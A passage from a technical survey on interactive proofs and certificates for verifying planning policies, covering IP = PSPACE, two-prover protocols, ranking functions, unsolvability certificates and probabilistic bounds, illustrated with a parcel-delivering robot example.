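This suggests a simple protocol, in which the prover plays the ∃ side and the verifier plays the ∀ side at random. For path halving, the prover names a midpoint, the verifier flips a coin to pick one half, and they repeat this until a single step remains for the verifier to check. But if the prover invents a path of 2ⁿ steps in which only one is impossible, the verifier has to choose the half containing that step n times in a row to find it, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

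Shamir's protocol merges the two claims into one, as sum-check does, so the verifier never has to guess which of them is false.

### Quantifiers as arithmetic

The parties first arithmetize the part of the formula after the quantifiers, as they would for sum-check, and obtain a polynomial Φ. They then replace each quantifier with an operation on polynomials:

- ∀x becomes a product, p(0) · p(1).
- ∃x becomes 1 − (1 − p(0))(1 − p(1)), which equals p(0) + p(1) − p(0)p(1).

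The second rule is the dual of the first, because a suitable x exists unless both values of x fail. The whole expression equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The result is never a large count, so the prime q has to be large only to keep the soundness error small.

But the degree grows too fast. Both factors in p(0) · p(1) still contain the variables of the earlier quantifiers, so each quantifier can double the degree in those variables. *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Jonathan Katz, 2011) gives a degree as high as 2ⁿ · 3m for a formula with n quantifiers and m clauses of three variables. At that degree, with 100 quantifiers, the prover's first message would be too long for the verifier to read.

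The remedy uses the fact that x² = x when x is 0 or 1. Replacing every power of x by x itself turns x³y + 4x² into xy + 4x, which has the same values at x = 0 and x = 1. The degree-reduction operator Rₓ does this to any polynomial p by drawing a straight line through its values at 0 and 1:

Rₓ p = (1 − x) · p(0) + x · p(1).

The parties insert these operators after each quantifier, one for every variable still in use. This version of the proof is due to Shen. Shamir had instead limited the doubling by rewriting the formula into a special form, which SLMath's *Worksheet 3* (2023) defines as having at most one ∀ between a variable's quantifier and any place where the variable appears.

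Degree reduction preserves a polynomial's values only at 0 and 1, but the verifier works with random values. The prover therefore has to justify each reduction in a separate round.

### Removing one operator per round

At the start of a round, the verifier has a claimed value v for an expression that begins with some operator. The prover sends a one-variable polynomial p, which should be the rest of the expression with x left open and the verifier's random numbers in place of the other variables. The verifier checks that p has a low enough degree and that it gives the value v:

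| Operator | Check |
|---|---|
| ∀x | p(0) · p(1) = v |
| ∃x | p(0) + p(1) − p(0)p(1) = v |
| Rₓ | (1 − r) · p(0) + r · p(1) = v, where r is the current random value of x |

The verifier then draws a new random number for x, which replaces any earlier one, and the value of p at that number becomes the next claim. When no operators are left, the verifier calculates Φ at the random numbers and compares the result with the last claim.

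### One universal and one existential quantifier

The formula ∀x ∃y (x and y have the same value) could describe a planning problem in which x is one of two situations a robot might face and y is one of two outcomes of its next action. Outcome 0 helps in situation 0 and outcome 1 in situation 1. The formula then means that for each situation, some outcome helps.

Here Φ = 1 − x − y + 2xy. Setting y to 0 gives 1 − x and setting it to 1 gives x, so the existential quantifier produces 1 − x(1 − x) = 1 − x + x². The degree in x has doubled to two. This polynomial equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so Rₓ reduces it to the constant 1. The universal quantifier then gives 1 · 1 = 1, so the formula is true.

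Φ already has degree 1 in each variable, so it needs no reduction. That leaves three operators, ∀x, Rₓ and ∃y. Modulo 101, an honest run might look like this:

| Operator | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Random number | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x | 1 | 1 · 1 = 1 | x = 5 | 1 |
| Rₓ | 1 − x + x² | (1 − 5) · 1 + 5 · 1 = 1 | x = 3 | 7 |
| ∃y | 5y − 2 | −2 + 3 − (−2)(3) = 7 | y = 8 | 38 |

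The verifier calculates Φ(3, 8) = 1 − 3 − 8 + 48 = 38 and accepts.

Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃y ∀x (x and y have the same value), which is false, since no single y matches both values of x. A prover that claims it is true has to send false polynomials:

| Operator | True polynomial | Prover sends | Random number | True value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∃y | 0 | y | y = 5 | 0 | 5 |
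| R_y | y − y² | y | y = 3 | 95 | 3 |
| ∀x | 5x − 2 | 2x + 1 | x = 8 | 38 | 17 |

Every message passes its check. In the first round, for example, 0 + 1 − 0 · 1 = 1. But the prover finally claims that Φ is 17 when x = 8 and y = 3. The verifier finds that the value is 38 and rejects.

As in sum-check, the chance that a false claim passes a given round is at most the polynomial's degree divided by 101. The polynomials are linear in the first and last rounds and can be quadratic in the middle one, so the soundness error is at most 4/101, or about 4%.

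### Rounds, error and cost

With n quantifiers there are n(n + 3)/2 operators, and so the same number of rounds. Jonathan Katz adds up the risks for a formula with m three-variable clauses. Each of the n quantifier rounds contributes 1/q. The last n reductions act directly on Φ, whose degree can be 3m, so each contributes 3m/q. The other n(n − 1)/2 reductions contribute 2/q each. In total,

soundness error ≤ (3mn + n²)/q.

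For 1,000 variables and 5,000 clauses, the protocol takes 501,500 rounds. With the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, the error is below 10⁻³¹.

A polynomial number of rounds can still be impractical. The path formula for a model with 300 variables has 270,000 quantified variables, so the protocol would take more than 36 billion rounds.

*Lecture 14* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) presents a more direct protocol for runs without uncertainty. It defines a polynomial that equals 1 when a run leads from state α to state β in exactly 2ⁱ steps and 0 otherwise. A run without uncertainty has only one midpoint, so the polynomial for 2ⁱ⁺¹ steps is the sum, over all possible midpoints γ, of the product of the 2ⁱ-step polynomial's values at (α, γ) and (γ, β). Sum-check replaces the bits of γ with random numbers, which leaves a claim about a product of two values. The prover then sends the polynomial's values along a line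 through both points, and the verifier checks the product and picks a random point on the line.

If a state has ℓ bits, each halving takes ℓ + 1 rounds and the whole protocol takes ℓ² + ℓ, which is 90,300 rounds for 300 bits. Barrington and Maciel describe all the prover's messages as linear, but those in the sum-check rounds have degree up to 2 and those along the line have degree up to 2ℓ. The soundness error is therefore larger than they state, up to 4ℓ²/q, but still tiny for a large prime q.

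When actions have several outcomes, summing over midpoints counts paths instead of showing whether one exists. The parties can instead apply the protocol to an ordinary program's run as it checks the policy. ℓ is then the size of the program's memory, which may be far larger than 300 bits.

In either protocol, the prover does the hard computation. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) describe the textbook prover as using polynomial memory but exponential time, because it works from a complete truth table. They argue that this running time is why nobody uses such protocols in practice. A later section covers the faster prover they build from binary decision diagrams. Unless P = PSPACE, every prover needs superpolynomial time in the worst case.

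### Success probability with no step limit

Path halving can also be written with probabilities. The chance of getting from X to Y in 2k steps is the sum, over all midpoints Z, of the chance of getting from X to Z in k steps times the chance of getting from Z to Y in k steps. But after 2ⁿ steps, the exact probability can have exponentially many digits. Arithmetic modulo a prime would give the verifier only a remainder, which doesn't determine whether the probability is at least θ.

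A different argument puts the question in PSPACE. With no step limit, the success probabilities satisfy a set of linear equations. For Parcel robot, let d be the probability of eventual delivery from the door and r the probability from the room. Then

d = ½r + ½d and r = ¾ + ¼d.

The first equation gives d = r, and the second then gives d = r = 1. In general, each state has one equation, and any state that cannot reach the goal gets the value 0.

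A model with n variables has up to 2ⁿ equations, too many to store. But some methods can solve N linear equations using memory proportional to a power of log N, because they recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them. When N is 2ⁿ, log N is n, so polynomial memory is enough. Goldsmith and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a coin-flipping program. For a flat model, such a program can compare the success probability with θ using memory logarithmic in the number of states. For a model written with variables, this becomes polynomial memory, and any problem that a program can solve with coin flips and polynomial memory can also be solved in polynomial memory without them.

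The prover can therefore run a program that compares the success probability with θ, and use either protocol to prove that the program outputs yes. The verifier never sees the probability, which might be too long to read.

### The limit for a single prover

No interactive proof with one prover can handle a problem outside PSPACE. The reason comes from the tree of all possible conversations between a prover and a given verifier. Each complete conversation has value 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. A point where the verifier speaks gets the average of the values directly after it, weighted by the probability of each message, and a point where the prover speaks gets the largest of the values directly after it, since the prover can choose its best message. The value at the root is the greatest probability with which any prover can get the claim accepted.

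The tree is exponentially large, but a conversation has only polynomially many messages. A program can therefore find the value at the root in polynomial memory by exploring one branch at a time and reusing its memory. That value is high if the claim is true and low if it is false, so the program can decide the question without a prover. The same calculation finds the prover's best messages, so an honest prover also needs only polynomial memory.

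### Interactive proofs as planning problems

This calculation is also a method for planning under uncertainty. The prover is an agent, its messages are actions, the verifier's random replies are outcomes, and acceptance is the goal. The value at the root is the probability that the best plan succeeds.

Papadimitriou studied problems of this kind in 1983 under the name "games against nature", in which a player who plans ahead faces an opponent that moves at random. Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) explains how these games relate to interactive proofs. In a game against nature, the player must win with probability at least 1/2 if the claim is true and less than 1/2 if it is false, so the two probabilities can be extremely close. In an interactive proof with public coins, the probability must be at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if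 it is false. Both kinds of game capture exactly the problems in PSPACE, even though the second requirement looks much stricter.

The wide gap makes good plans hard to find, even approximately. Feigenbaum describes a game in which a player and a random opponent take turns setting the variables of a formula, and the player wants the formula to be true. Any PSPACE problem can be turned into a game of this kind that the player can win with certainty if the answer is yes, but with only exponentially small probability if the answer is no. A method that could roughly estimate the best plan's success probability would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

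In another of Feigenbaum's examples, a traveller must cross a network whose links may fail before each move, with probabilities that depend on where the traveller is. Approximating the best chance of getting across is PSPACE-hard, even if the estimate is allowed to be off by an exponentially large factor. Estimating the success probability of one given plan with a step limit is much easier, because the verifier can simulate the plan.

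Interactive proofs can also settle some questions about whether a plan exists. Littman and colleagues report that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any plan meets a success threshold within a polynomial number of steps, even if the plan may be too large to write down. Because PSPACE is closed under complement, a prover can also show that no such plan exists, or that there is no strong cyclic policy below a given polynomial size.

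Without limits on steps or size, deciding whether any strong cyclic policy exists is EXP-complete, and no interactive proof with a single prover is known for it. If a small policy exists, the prover can send it and prove that it works. But if the claim is that no policy exists, the prover has nothing to send. An interactive proof for every such claim would imply EXP = PSPACE, which few researchers expect but nobody has ruled out.

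### Two provers that cannot talk to each other

A verifier can check these claims if it has two provers and can stop them from communicating with each other. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved that MIP, the class of problems with multi-prover interactive proofs, equals NEXP. Two provers are enough for every problem in this class. NEXP consists of the questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. It contains EXP, so it includes the claim that a model has no strong cyclic policy.

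A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already received. A second, isolated prover that receives only one question can't do this, so its answers are like entries in a table written in advance. The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then picks one at random and puts it to the second. If the two answers to that question differ, the verifier rejects.

To fool the verifier, the first prover usually has to depart from the table somewhere. With 1,000 questions, the verifier catches such a departure with probability at least 1/1,000. After 20,000 repetitions, the probability that cheating goes undetected is below e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand and talk between repetitions, as long as they can't communicate during a repetition.

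The table can be exponentially long because the verifier never reads all of it. A table proving that no policy exists could record every step of an exhaustive search that found none. Spot checks would almost certainly miss a single wrong entry in that record. The provers therefore answer from a low-degree extension of the record, a low-degree polynomial over a finite field that agrees with the record on its original inputs. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at most points, so changing even one entry changes most of the values the verifier might ask for.

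The verifier uses random questions to test that the answers are close to a low-degree polynomial. It then runs the sum-check protocol to confirm that every entry in the record follows from earlier ones. In the last step of sum-check, it can't calculate the polynomial's value, so it looks the value up in the table.

Babai and colleagues showed that honest provers need only exponential time for problems in EXP. Their theorem also gives a firmer guarantee than IP = PSPACE, because some problems with two-prover proofs are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved this for problems with single-prover proofs.

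## Invariants and ranking functions for policies that retry

The protocols in the last two sections need many rounds of messages, and the last one also needs a second prover. For a policy that retries until it succeeds, one message is often sufficient, because the prover can explain why the policy succeeds in a form that the verifier can check one state at a time.

### Two conditions to check

To certify that a policy is strong cyclic, the prover sends an invariant and a ranking function. The invariant I is a set of states that contains the start and that no outcome of the policy can leave. The ranking function r gives each state in I a whole number, 0 or above. The verifier checks that the start is in I, and then checks two conditions for every state s in I that is not a goal state:

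1. The agent can use the policy's action in s, and every outcome of that action is in I.
2. At least one outcome has a lower rank than s.

For Parcel robot, I contains all three states, and the rank is the number of lucky outcomes the robot still needs.

| State | Rank | Action | Outcomes and their ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the door | 2 | Push | Room (1), door (2) |
| In the room | 1 | Lift | Delivered (0), door (2) |
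| Delivered | 0 | None | None |

Every outcome is in I, and both actions have an outcome with a lower rank, so the certificate is valid. It does not use the probabilities.

If a policy is not allowed to loop, the second condition is stricter, and every outcome must have a lower rank than the current state. The rank then falls at every step, so the policy reaches the goal within r(start) steps whatever happens. If r(start) is at most h, this proves universal success within h steps. Parcel robot has no such certificate, because a failed push leaves the robot at the door, and the door can't have a lower rank than itself.

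The planner in *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* turns the search for a policy into a logical formula and gives it to a general-purpose solver. One rule in the formula defines when a state is within j + 1 steps of the goal. The planner finds strong cyclic policies if the rule requires at least one next state to be within j steps, and policies that never loop if it requires all next states to be.

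### Soundness and completeness

The conditions are sound. The policy starts in I and condition 1 keeps it there, so I contains every state the policy can reach. From any reachable non-goal state s, condition 2 supplies an outcome of lower rank. Ranks are whole numbers and can't fall forever, so repeatedly following these outcomes leads from s to a goal state in at most r(s) steps, which makes the policy strong cyclic.

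The conditions are also complete, meaning that every strong cyclic policy has a certificate. Let I be the set of states the policy can reach, and let r(s) be the length of the shortest path from s to the goal. The first step of a shortest path leads to a state that is one step closer, so condition 2 holds. For a policy that always succeeds, the prover instead sets r(s) to the length of the longest path. This length is finite because a loop would let the policy run forever, and every outcome of an action reduces it.

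A shortest path has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps, so n bits are enough for any rank, even for a policy that takes 2³⁰⁰ steps, which the prover could not unroll.

### Describing many states at once

A list of all the states in I might have 2ⁿ entries, so the prover needs a shorter description. *Compact Policies* has an example in which a shorter description is easy to find. A car has to drive along a road from location 0 to location m. It may get a flat tyre on each drive to the next location, and it can change the tyre only where there is a spare. Every location starts with one spare. The car may or may not use each spare it passes, so the number of states the policy can reach is exponential in m.

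The invariant is still short. Every location ahead of the car has its spare, and so does the car's current location if the car has a flat tyre. At location i, let the rank be 2(m − i) with good tyres and 2(m − i) + 1 with a flat. Changing the tyre and driving on each lower the rank by at least 1, even if driving causes a flat. The car therefore arrives within 2m steps, regardless of when flats occur.

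If the prover describes I and r with arbitrary formulas, checking the conditions is a coNP problem, since one state that breaks them is a short proof that the certificate is wrong. The verifier can use the sum-check protocol to confirm that the number of such states is zero. This works even for policies that run for exponentially many steps, as long as the certificate is short.

But some strong cyclic policies probably have no short certificate. If they all did, one could decide whether a policy is strong cyclic by guessing a certificate and checking it in coNP. PSPACE would then equal Σ₂ᴾ, which few researchers expect. A later section covers certificates that are too large to read.

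### What planners already compute

If a planner outputs only a policy, the verifier must find I and r itself. Most planners have already computed both, or something close to them, by the time they finish.

One family of planners repeatedly pretends that the agent can choose the outcome of each action. It finds an ordinary step-by-step plan on that assumption, then plans again for the outcomes it had ignored. It includes the planner in *PRP Rebooted* (2023), which outperformed four leading planners in 17 of 18 benchmark domains. *Compact Policies* lists three conditions under which such a collection of plans forms a strong cyclic policy:

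- The start has a plan.
- If a state's plan relies on a certain outcome, the state that this outcome leads to has the rest of the same plan.
- Every other possible outcome also leads to a state with a plan.

These conditions form a certificate. The states with plans are an invariant, and the length of each state's plan is its rank, because the outcome that the plan relies on leads to a state whose plan is one step shorter.

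Another family of planners works backwards from the goal and stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (Jensen and Veloso, 2000) describes the method. In each round, the planner adds states with an action whose outcomes all lead into the set built so far. If there are none, it adds states with an action that has at least one outcome in that set, then removes those from which the action could lead outside the enlarged set. The final set is an invariant if it contains the start. The round in which the planner added a state is close to a rank, but the removals can put states in the wrong order when a state has several possible actions. The planner can get reliable ranks by searching backwards from the goal through the finished policy.

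The solver-based planner in *Compact Policies* needs to add the least to its solution, because the solution already records which of the policy's internal states are reachable and, for each of these, a number of steps within which the policy can get to the goal.

### From possible success to certain success

A valid certificate shows that success always remains possible. To conclude that the policy will succeed, the verifier also has to assume something about how outcomes occur. Suppose that each outcome has a fixed positive probability. Let R be the highest rank in I, and let ε be the smallest probability with which any action in the policy lowers the rank. From any state in I, the policy reaches the goal within R steps with probability at least εᴿ. If it doesn't, it is still in I and has the same chance again, so

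probability of not reaching the goal within kR steps ≤ (1 − εᴿ)ᵏ.

This tends to zero as k grows, so the policy succeeds with probability 1.

For Parcel robot, R = 2 and ε = 1/2, so the chance of success in any two steps is at least 1/4. The actual probabilities give the tighter bound of 3/8 from earlier, so the probability that it fails for 20 steps is at most (5/8)¹⁰, or about 0.9%. The exact value is about 0.07%, and the next section covers certificates for numbers like this.

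A policy that succeeds with probability 1 may still take far too long. Jensen and Veloso tested their planner on walking along a beam with up to 4,096 positions, where an agent that falls must start again from the beginning. The distance to the far end is a valid ranking function. But if the agent falls on 1% of its steps, it crosses the longest beam in fewer than one attempt in 10¹⁷.

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, compare this probabilistic assumption with the definition of fairness given earlier, under which an action taken infinitely often in a state must produce each of its outcomes infinitely often. When the goal is to reach certain states, the two assumptions lead to the same result, because a policy succeeds with probability 1 exactly when it succeeds on every fair run.

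The two assumptions can give different results when a goal concerns the order of events. In an example from the same paper, an agent moves between three places in a row, and from the middle it may go left or right. The goal is to visit left, middle and left in immediate succession. One possible run repeats left, middle, right, middle for ever. This run is fair, because the agent goes both ways from the middle infinitely often, but it never reaches the goal. An agent that moves at random reaches it with probability 1. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin found that several published planning algorithms were incorrect under their stated assumption because the two assumptions had been confused.

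### When fairness is the wrong assumption

If an opponent can hold the door shut, the parcel robot may push forever, even though its certificate is still valid. A planning model can allow for this by labelling each action as fair or adversarial. For such models, *Compact Policies* uses a version of the certificate that requires at least one outcome of each fair action, and every outcome of each adversarial action, to have a lower rank. If pushing is labelled as adversarial, the robot's policy has no certificate.

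Some actions are fair only as long as the agent doesn't undo their effects. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) discusses a robot that has to clear a tower of blocks. The model records whether any blocks are left but not how many, so removing a block has two possible outcomes, "some left" and "none left". A robot that keeps removing blocks must eventually clear the tower, provided it doesn't keep adding them.

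A policy that repeatedly removes a block from a tower and puts it back has a valid invariant and ranking function, because in the model any removal might clear the tower. But if the tower has two blocks, the policy will never clear it.

To rule out such policies, Rodriguez and colleagues attach a condition to each fairness assumption. An action that occurs infinitely often in a state must produce all its outcomes infinitely often, but only if certain other actions, such as adding blocks, eventually stop. For problems about quantities that rise and fall, an earlier procedure called SIEVE tests whether a policy can loop for ever:

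1. Draw a graph of the states the policy can reach, with an arrow for each possible step.
2. Delete an arrow if its action reduces some quantity and no path back to the start of the arrow increases it.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete, and accept the policy if the remaining graph has no loops.

If the robot puts each block on the table, SIEVE deletes the arrows for removing a block. This breaks the loop, so SIEVE accepts the policy. If the robot puts the blocks back on the tower, the loop remains and SIEVE rejects the policy. The test runs in time polynomial in the number of states the policy can reach. *Solving QNP and FOND+ with Generating, Testing and Forbidding* (2025) builds a planner around a test of this kind. The planner generates strong cyclic policies, tests them under the stated fairness assumptions, and forbids those that fail before searching again.

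Persistent faults can also break fairness. Suppose Parcel robot's door is jammed on one day in a hundred. On those days every push fails, so the probability of failure never drops below 1%, however long the robot tries. The earlier calculation, which treats each push as a new chance, gives a bound of 0.9% after 20 steps and less after that. If the model included the jammed door as a separate state, the policy would have no certificate, because the robot can't reach the goal from that state.

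Wear can make each retry less likely to work. If the first push works with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on, each push could work, but the chance that none ever does is about 29%. The proof of success with probability 1 requires the chance of progress to stay above some fixed positive number.

### Proving that a policy fails

Suppose a failed lift now breaks the robot permanently instead of returning it to the door. The robot will eventually get into the room and then gets one attempt to lift, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. If the prover leaves the broken state out of I, condition 1 fails, because a lift can lead out of I. If the prover includes it, condition 2 fails, because a broken robot stays broken and can't reach a lower rank.

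To prove that a policy isn't strong cyclic, a prover can send a run that ends in a state from which the goal can't be reached, along with a trap. The trap is a set of states that contains the end of the run but no goal state, and no outcome of the policy can leave it. For the breakable robot, the run is door, room, broken, and the trap contains only the broken state. Every policy that isn't strong cyclic has such a proof, but the run may be exponentially long.

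*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a ranking function that measures the distance to failure, so the prover doesn't have to send a run or identify the trap. For a single policy, goal states have rank ∞. For any other state, let m be the lowest rank among its outcomes. The state's rank must be at least m if all the outcomes have the same rank, and at least m + 1 if they don't. Any state with a finite rank then has a success probability below 1. For the breakable robot, valid ranks are 0 for broken, 1 for the room, 2 for the door and ∞ for delivered.

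The proof starts from a state with a finite rank. Let s be a state of lowest rank among those reachable from it. If the outcomes of s had different ranks, one of them would have a lower rank than s, which is impossible. They therefore all have the same rank as s, and the same argument applies to their outcomes. From s onwards, the policy reaches only states of this finite rank, so it never reaches a goal state. Chatterjee and colleagues checked the proof in Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, and used it to generate a formally verified certificate checker.

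### Proving that no policy works

A prover may also want to show that no policy can succeed. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) introduced certificates of this for tasks where every action has one certain outcome. An "inductive certificate" is a set of states that contains the start but no goal state, and that no available action can leave. Such a set exists exactly when the task is unsolvable. If no goal state is reachable, the set of all reachable states is an inductive certificate.

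The same idea works for uncertain actions if the verifier treats each outcome as a separate action. The certificate then shows that the agent can't reach the goal even with perfect luck. This is a stronger claim than that no strong cyclic policy exists. For example, the breakable robot has no strong cyclic policy if pushing and lifting are its only actions, but it has no such certificate because it may well deliver its parcel.

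A prover can show in rounds that no strong cyclic policy exists. The broken state is a trap, so a strong cyclic policy must never risk entering it, which rules out lifting in the room. Without lifting, the door and the room together form a second trap that contains the start. In general, the prover sends a series of traps, and after each one the verifier rules out every action that might lead into it. If no strong cyclic policy exists, the series always ends with a trap that contains the start.

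Jensen and Veloso describe a similar problem, in which a robot has to lift a block while a baby may hit it and break it at any moment. No strong cyclic policy exists, but trying to lift the block is still the only sensible action. They therefore propose an "optimistic" planner, whose plans guarantee only that reaching the goal is possible.

### What certificates of unsolvability cost

The verifier can check an inductive certificate in time polynomial in the certificate's size if the set of states is represented as a binary decision diagram or as a formula of certain restricted kinds. For each action, it builds a diagram of all the steps that the action allows from states in the set, then tests whether all those steps end in the set.

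Eriksson (2019), in *Certifying Planning Systems*, tested writing and checking certificates on 697 unsolvable tasks, using a standard planner with two different methods of detecting dead ends. Across both methods, the ordinary planner proved unsolvability in 467 runs, each limited to 30 minutes. A version that also wrote certificates finished 382 of these (82%). The verifier had four hours per certificate, confirmed 333 of the 382 (87%), and found none invalid. The certificates averaged about 530 mebibytes, and the largest was over 8.5 gibibytes.

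Eriksson, Röger and Helmert proposed a more flexible format in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (2018). A proof in this format shows that one set of states after another is dead, meaning no successful plan passes through it. The proof is complete once it shows that the start, or every goal state, is dead. Eriksson reports that the planner could write such proofs in 93% of the runs it solved and that the verifier confirmed 97% of them. But these figures cover five versions of the planner, three of which solved no fewer tasks when writing proofs. With the two methods used for inductive certificates, the planner wrote 384 proofs, only two more than before, and the verifier confirmed 354.

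The main advantage of the newer format is speed. Checking was often 10 times faster and occasionally 1,000 times faster. An inductive certificate makes the verifier repeat the planner's search one state at a time, while a proof lets it handle all the searched states as a single set.

### Recent certificate checkers

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to plan costs. Its certificates prove that no plan has a cost below a given bound, so a prover can show that its plan is optimal. The verifier again needs only polynomial time.

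Others have worked on making the checkers themselves trustworthy. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* presents a checker for Eriksson's certificates, written and proved correct in the proof language Lean. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes similar work in Isabelle for problems whose actions take time and can overlap. In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Traytel (2026) used AI models to write an Isabelle proof that the cost certificates are sound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the main theorem's proof under Traytel's guidance, and Claude Fable 5 wrote the rest with little help.

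These checkers for unsolvability and cost assume that each action has only one possible outcome. They already test whether an action can lead out of a set, which is most of what condition 1 requires. To handle strong cyclic policies, they would have to apply this test to every outcome of the policy's action and also check that at least one outcome has a lower rank.

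## Numerical certificates for the probability of success

An invariant and a ranking function can show that a policy eventually succeeds, but not that it succeeds with probability at least 0.85 or takes four steps on average. For claims like these, the prover can send one number per state, and the verifier compares each number with the numbers for the possible next states. The verifier needs the exact outcome probabilities and a model with few enough states to check one by one.

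### Upper bounds

Suppose the prover sends a number x(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s, as a bound on the probability of reaching the goal from s. The Bellman operator B performs one round of the backwards calculation from the first section. It produces new numbers, Bx, by giving each goal state the value 1 and every other state the average of x over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If pₖ(s) is again the probability of success within k steps, then pₖ₊₁ = Bpₖ. B leaves the true success probabilities unchanged, so they are a fixed point of B.

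If Bx ≤ x in every state, x is an upper bound on the true probabilities. The proof starts from p₀, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so p₀ ≤ x. Raising the numbers that go into an average can't lower the result, so p₁ = Bp₀ ≤ Bx ≤ x. Repeating the step gives pₖ ≤ x for every k, and pₖ approaches the true success probability as k grows.

Consider a version of Parcel robot in which a lift still delivers the parcel with probability 3/4, but a failed lift is equally likely to return the robot to the door or break it permanently. Each of these has probability 1/8. If d and r are the success probabilities from the door and the room, then d = ½r + ½d and r = ¾ + ⅛d, so both equal 6/7, or about 0.857. A prover can certify an upper bound of 0.9 with these numbers:

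| State | x | Average one step later |
|---|---|---|
| At the door | 0.9 | ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.9 |
| In the room | 0.9 | ¾ · 1 + ⅛ · 0.9 + ⅛ · 0 = 0.8625 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 |
| Delivered | 1 | 1 |

No number rises, so the verifier accepts. If the prover claimed an upper bound of 0.85 from both places, the room's number would rise to at least 0.85625, and the verifier would reject.

### Why lower bounds need a ranking function

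The mirror-image rule, which accepts x as a lower bound whenever x ≤ Bx, is unsound. Suppose the prover sends 1 for every state. Every average is then also 1, even for the broken state, which only leads back to itself. So x ≤ Bx holds, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that the robot always delivers its parcel.

The broken state's equation is x = x, which every number satisfies. If the broken state has value c, the other equations hold when the door and the room both have value (6 + c)/7. Every c from 0 to 1 therefore gives a fixed point, but only c = 0 gives the true probabilities. The other fixed points are called spurious. Their values are too high, so they are valid upper bounds but not valid lower bounds.

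Chatterjee and colleagues exclude them by adding a ranking function whose values may be infinite. Goal states have rank 0. For every other state s, the verifier checks three conditions:

1. x(s) ≤ (Bx)(s).
2. The rank of s is at least 1 more than the lowest rank among its outcomes.
3. If x(s) is positive, the rank of s is finite.

The broken state's rank must be at least 1 more than itself, so it must be infinite and the state's value must be 0. The claim of 1 everywhere therefore fails. An honest prover can certify a lower bound of 0.85 by sending that value for both the door and the room, with ranks 2 and 1 respectively. The average is 0.85 from the door and 0.85625 from the room, so neither is below the claimed value.

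To see why the conditions are sound, suppose that some x(s) exceeds the true probability p(s). Among the states where the excess is largest, take one with the lowest rank. Its value is positive, so its rank is finite. Its excess is at most the average excess of its outcomes, and none of them has a larger excess, so they all have the same excess as the state. But one of these outcomes has a lower rank, which contradicts the choice of state.

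The conditions are also complete, because the prover can send the true probabilities and the lengths of the shortest paths to the goal. If x is 1 on an invariant and 0 outside it, the conditions reduce to those for strong cyclic policies.

Claims with a step limit don't need ranks. The prover sends a number for each state and each count of steps left, so no number can depend on itself. Non-goal states get 0 when no steps remain. For the original Parcel robot, 40 such numbers can certify that the chance of failing to reach the goal within 20 steps is about 0.07%.

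### Expected time

To bound the average time that a policy takes, the prover can send a ranking supermartingale. This is a function V that is never negative and falls by at least 1 in expectation at every step until the policy reaches the goal. For the original Parcel robot, which never breaks, V can be 4 at the door, 2 in the room and 0 after delivery:

- From the door, the expected next value is ½ · 2 + ½ · 4 = 3.
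- From the room, it is ¾ · 0 + ¼ · 4 = 1.

V starts at 4, falls by at least 1 in expectation with each step the robot takes, and can't go below 0, so the robot delivers its parcel in at most four steps on average. *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2021) gives the general rule that if V falls by at least ε in expectation at each step, the process ends with probability 1, in at most V(start)/ε steps on average.

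An ordinary ranking function only needs one outcome to have a lower rank, however unlikely it is. If lifts worked with probability 1/4 instead of 3/4, the ranks 2, 1 and 0 would still be valid, but a lift would raise the average rank from 1 to 1.5. The smallest ranking supermartingale would then have the values 12, 10 and 0, so the expected time would be 12 steps. For the agent crossing a beam in the previous section, a ranking supermartingale would have to start above 10¹⁷, so the verifier would notice the problem.

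A bound on the average number of steps is a weak guarantee about individual runs. For example, an average of four steps implies only that the chance of a run needing more than 20 is at most 4/21, or about 19%.

Chatterjee and colleagues extend their certificates to expected costs. Expected time is the case where each step costs 1. Infinity can then be a spurious fixed point, because ∞ = 1 + ∞. A prover that claims the expected time is infinite must therefore also show that the policy may never reach the goal, using the ranks from the previous section that measure distance to failure.

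### One policy or every policy

A Markov decision process is a probabilistic planning model that leaves the choice of action open. Chatterjee and colleagues certify bounds on the best and worst success probabilities that any policy can achieve. The verifier checks the average after each action separately:

| Claim | Condition on the averages | Condition on the ranks |
|---|---|---|
| No policy does better than x | Every action's average is at most x | None |
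| Every policy does at least as well as x | Every action's average is at least x | Every action can lower the rank |
| Some policy does at least as well as x | Some action's average is at least x | An action that meets the condition on averages can lower the rank |
| Some policy does no better than x | Some action's average is at most x | None |

The rank conditions apply only where x is positive. For a fixed policy there is just one action per state, so the distinctions disappear.

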